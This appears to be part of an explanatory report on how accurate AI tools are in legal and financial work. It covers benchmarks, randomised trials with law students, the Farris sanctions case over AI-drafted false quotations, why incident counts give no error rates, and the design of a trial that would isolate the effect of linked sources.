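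Other recent evaluations show that leading models still make many errors. On Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, a set of 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law, the best model in October 2026 scored 75%. On Vals AI's *CorpFin*, which tests understanding of long credit agreements, the best score in August was 73%. NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026), released with Vals AI in November, reports omissions as its main finding. None of the three compares the same model with and without linked sources, so they don't show how links affect errors.

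### Law students with and without AI

Tests of AI output alone do not measure what people do with the answers. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 60 law students each completed four tasks, such as drafting a contract or a client memo, some with GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 cut the time taken by 12% to 32% but changed average grades little, by between −0.07 and +0.24 on a four-point scale.

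In a larger trial in late 2024, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues gave second- and third-year law students one of two AI tools or none (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2026). One tool, Vincent AI, then owned by vLex, searches legal materials, writes from what it finds and cites its sources. The other, OpenAI's o1-preview, was an early *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it had no legal database.

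AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the trial's registration, describes how three groups of students rotated through the conditions. Each group did two of the six tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI, and no two groups worked under the same condition on the same task. This rotation prevents one strong group from making one tool look good on all six tasks.

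The team planned for 153 students, but the number who took part is slightly uncertain. Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of one of the two law schools, gives 127, as do reports on the preprint. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* gives 137 for the published version, whose abstract doesn't include a number. Either way, each task had a little over 40 students per condition.

Law professors graded each paper from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and averaged the five scores. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the preprint's results, compared with students who had no AI:

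| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, on four of six tasks | 8% to 15% higher | 10% to 28% higher |
| Time taken, on five of six tasks | 14% to 37% less | 12% to 28% less |
| Productivity | 38% to 115% higher | 34% to 140% higher |
| Hallucinations, all papers | 3 | 11 |

The published abstract gives productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. Productivity means the quality score divided by the minutes students reported taking. Work that scores 4 after 100 minutes has a productivity of 0.040, and work that scores 4.4 after 70 minutes has 0.063, or 57% more. The measure rewards speed so heavily that a poor memo scoring 2 after 20 minutes would rank above an excellent one scoring 6 after 80, although a client would prefer the excellent one.

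Quality improved mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Students using o1-preview also produced better analysis on three tasks. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview clearly helped when students analysed a single document they had been given. Neither tool improved quality on the only transactional task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement.

Students who used Vincent produced clearer and more polished work, but it was not reliably more accurate. A supervising lawyer who takes polish as a sign of care could be worse off with such a memo, though the trial didn't test that.

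The preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that students using Vincent, an AI tool that cites its sources, produced roughly as many hallucinations as students working without AI. This is the best trial evidence so far that such a tool can save time without adding fabrications.

But these are very small numbers. If 127 students each handed in two papers per condition, there were three hallucinations in 254 papers with Vincent and 11 in 254 with o1-preview. If each of the 14 hallucinations had been equally likely to come from either tool, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. Several may also have come from the same paper, which would make chance a more likely explanation.

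The trial also can't show that retrieval caused the difference. Vincent was built on GPT-4o, an older kind of model than o1-preview. Vincent also supplied ready-made prompts for common tasks, so students needed less skill to get a useful answer. The researchers would have had to compare Vincent with the same model and prompts but no legal database to isolate the effect of retrieval. They would also have had to hide the links from some Vincent users to measure the effect of the citations.

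Clio, which now sells Vincent, overstates the findings when it writes that AI can turn hours of work into minutes without introducing new errors. Time savings with Vincent were 14% to 37%, and a similar number of hallucinations doesn't mean there were no new errors. vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access to their tools but didn't fund the trial.

### The 2026 follow-up

Reviewers may also become worse at spotting errors if they rely on a model for their early thinking. A later trial at the University of Minnesota, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, is relevant to this risk. Midwest Frontier AI lists Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz as the paper's authors.

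Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes the design. About 100 students received a package of legal materials and completed four tasks in order:

1. Write a memo summarising the law in the materials.
2. Answer multiple-choice questions on it.
3. Write a second memo applying the law to a set of facts.
4. Revise the second memo.

Only one of the two groups of students had AI for the first task. Neither group had it for the second and third tasks, and both had it for the last. The students who started with AI wrote better first memos in less time, and they also did better on the next two tasks without it. Schwarcz attributes this to a firmer grasp of the legal framework.

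This is some evidence that a lawyer can use AI for a first draft and still be able to judge the result. But the students already had all the relevant materials, so the trial doesn't show whether they would notice if something were missing.

In the revision task, weaker memos improved when students revised them with AI, but stronger ones got worse. Law360 reports that tiredness and time pressure may have contributed. Chance may have contributed too, because a student who scores unusually high on one attempt will tend to score lower on the next, whatever tool they use. Every student had AI for the revision, so there was no comparison group to separate these explanations.

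### *United States v. Farris*

Real cases show what can happen when a busy professional uses a source-based tool without checking its output. John Farris pleaded guilty to drug charges in Kentucky and appealed against the longer sentence he received for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had an employee upload court documents to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's legal assistant, to produce a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours and filed it.

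In *United States v. Farris* (2026), Sixth Circuit judges first became suspicious of a brief because its file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that didn't appear in the cited sources, although all three sources were real. The brief also cited *United States v. Washington* as reversing a similar sentence increase, when the court had upheld it. It cited *United States v. Anthony* for the point that nobody had shown the defendant to be a supervisor, but the defendant in *Anthony* had admitted being one.

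Howe accepted that AI had generated the errors and that he hadn't properly checked the draft. He had never faced discipline in his 40-year career. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible disciplinary proceedings. It also ordered a new lawyer to file new briefs, which delayed the decision on his client's sentence.

These errors were consequential, and they came from a product that a leading legal publisher marketed to lawyers. A check that only looked up the cited cases would have missed all of them. An exact text comparison would have caught the quotation errors, and reading *Washington* would have shown that the case was decided the other way.

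*Farris* establishes that lawyers can't treat a specialised tool's quotations as already verified, but it doesn't show that the design of evidence-linked answers was to blame. The opinion doesn't describe what CoCounsel showed Howe, so the draft may have included links that he never opened, or none at all. He had also used it to draft a brief from uploaded documents rather than to answer a research question. The court cited Magesh and colleagues as a warning about trusted providers, but that study tested earlier products.

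### Why incident reports give no rates

*Farris* now has an entry in the AI Incident Database (2026), which lists the parties involved and the harm alleged. Neither this database nor Charlotin's can show an error rate, because nobody publishes how often people use these tools.

Comparing tools by their incidents is harder still, because some errors are more likely to come to light. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs using a tool with linked sources and 4,000 using one without. All the numbers here are invented:

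| | Linked sources | No sources |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Briefs with a serious error | 20 (2%) | 120 (3%) |
| Share of those errors that come to light | 25% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 5 | 60 |

By raw count, the tool without sources looks 12 times as dangerous as the one with them. Per brief, it looks three times as dangerous (1.5% against 0.5%). The true ratio is only one and a half, because a smaller share of the evidence-linked tool's errors is detected. Clio itself observes that retrieval shifts the risk from fabricated authorities toward mischaracterised real ones. If so, a larger share of the remaining errors will go unnoticed, and incident counts will tend to exaggerate how much evidence-linked tools help.

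Totals can mislead in other ways. Clio puts AI-related sanctions in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000, the highest quarterly figure so far, but $109,700 of that came from a single penalty against an Oregon lawyer. Clio also cites 362 AI incidents across all sectors in 2025, up 55% in a year, but AI use and the number of people looking for mistakes grew too.

Outside the courts, the known cases are mainly the faulty reports from Deloitte, EY and KPMG. All three had citations, which didn't prevent the errors but helped considerably in exposing them. We can't judge the firms' other work from these reports, because they drew attention for being bad. Financial and compliance advice has no public register of such cases, probably more because the work is confidential than because it is safe. A client who pays too much tax on bad advice may never find out, and a firm that discovers its error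 has a strong incentive to settle privately.

### The missing trials

No trial has yet varied only the citations and then graded the legal or financial work that people produced. A trial that separated the two effects of linking would need three groups of professionals working on the same questions:

- One group receives answers that the model wrote from memory.
- Another receives answers that the same model wrote from retrieved passages, with the links removed.
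- The last receives those same retrieval-based answers with the links in place.

Comparing the groups without links would show how much the source text improves the answer, and comparing the two groups with retrieval-based answers would show how much readers gain from being able to check the answer. A firm deciding whether to pay for links to exact passages needs the second figure, which nobody can currently provide.

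Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Each group would need about 430 memos for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in seriously wrong memos from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,140 for a fall from 4% to 2%. The law student trial had around 250 papers per condition, spread over six tasks. If each participant completed ten memos, the trial would need fewer people but more memos in total, because one person's memos tend to resemble each other.

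Graders would also need to record how serious each error was. The student trial gave accuracy one score out of seven, which doesn't separate a memo with several wrong page numbers from one that misses a filing deadline. The finance benchmark partly addresses this by treating some facts as essential, so an answer can't make up for a fatal mistake with correct background. A trial could go further by asking graders what the client would have lost.

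The participants should be practising professionals rather than students. Students have less knowledge to help them catch errors, so links might help them more, and they don't face the pressures that affect how often a lawyer opens sources.

Finance and compliance need separate trials because results from legal memos may not apply to them. A compliance officer may approve hundreds of transactions a day and spend seconds on each, and an adviser's mistake may depend on facts about the client that no document contains. Taking links away from people advising real clients would be hard to justify, but firms could run trials on closed files. A bank could take past cases for which the regulator has since settled the right answer, remove the outcomes, and test which version of the tool leads staff to the right decision more often.
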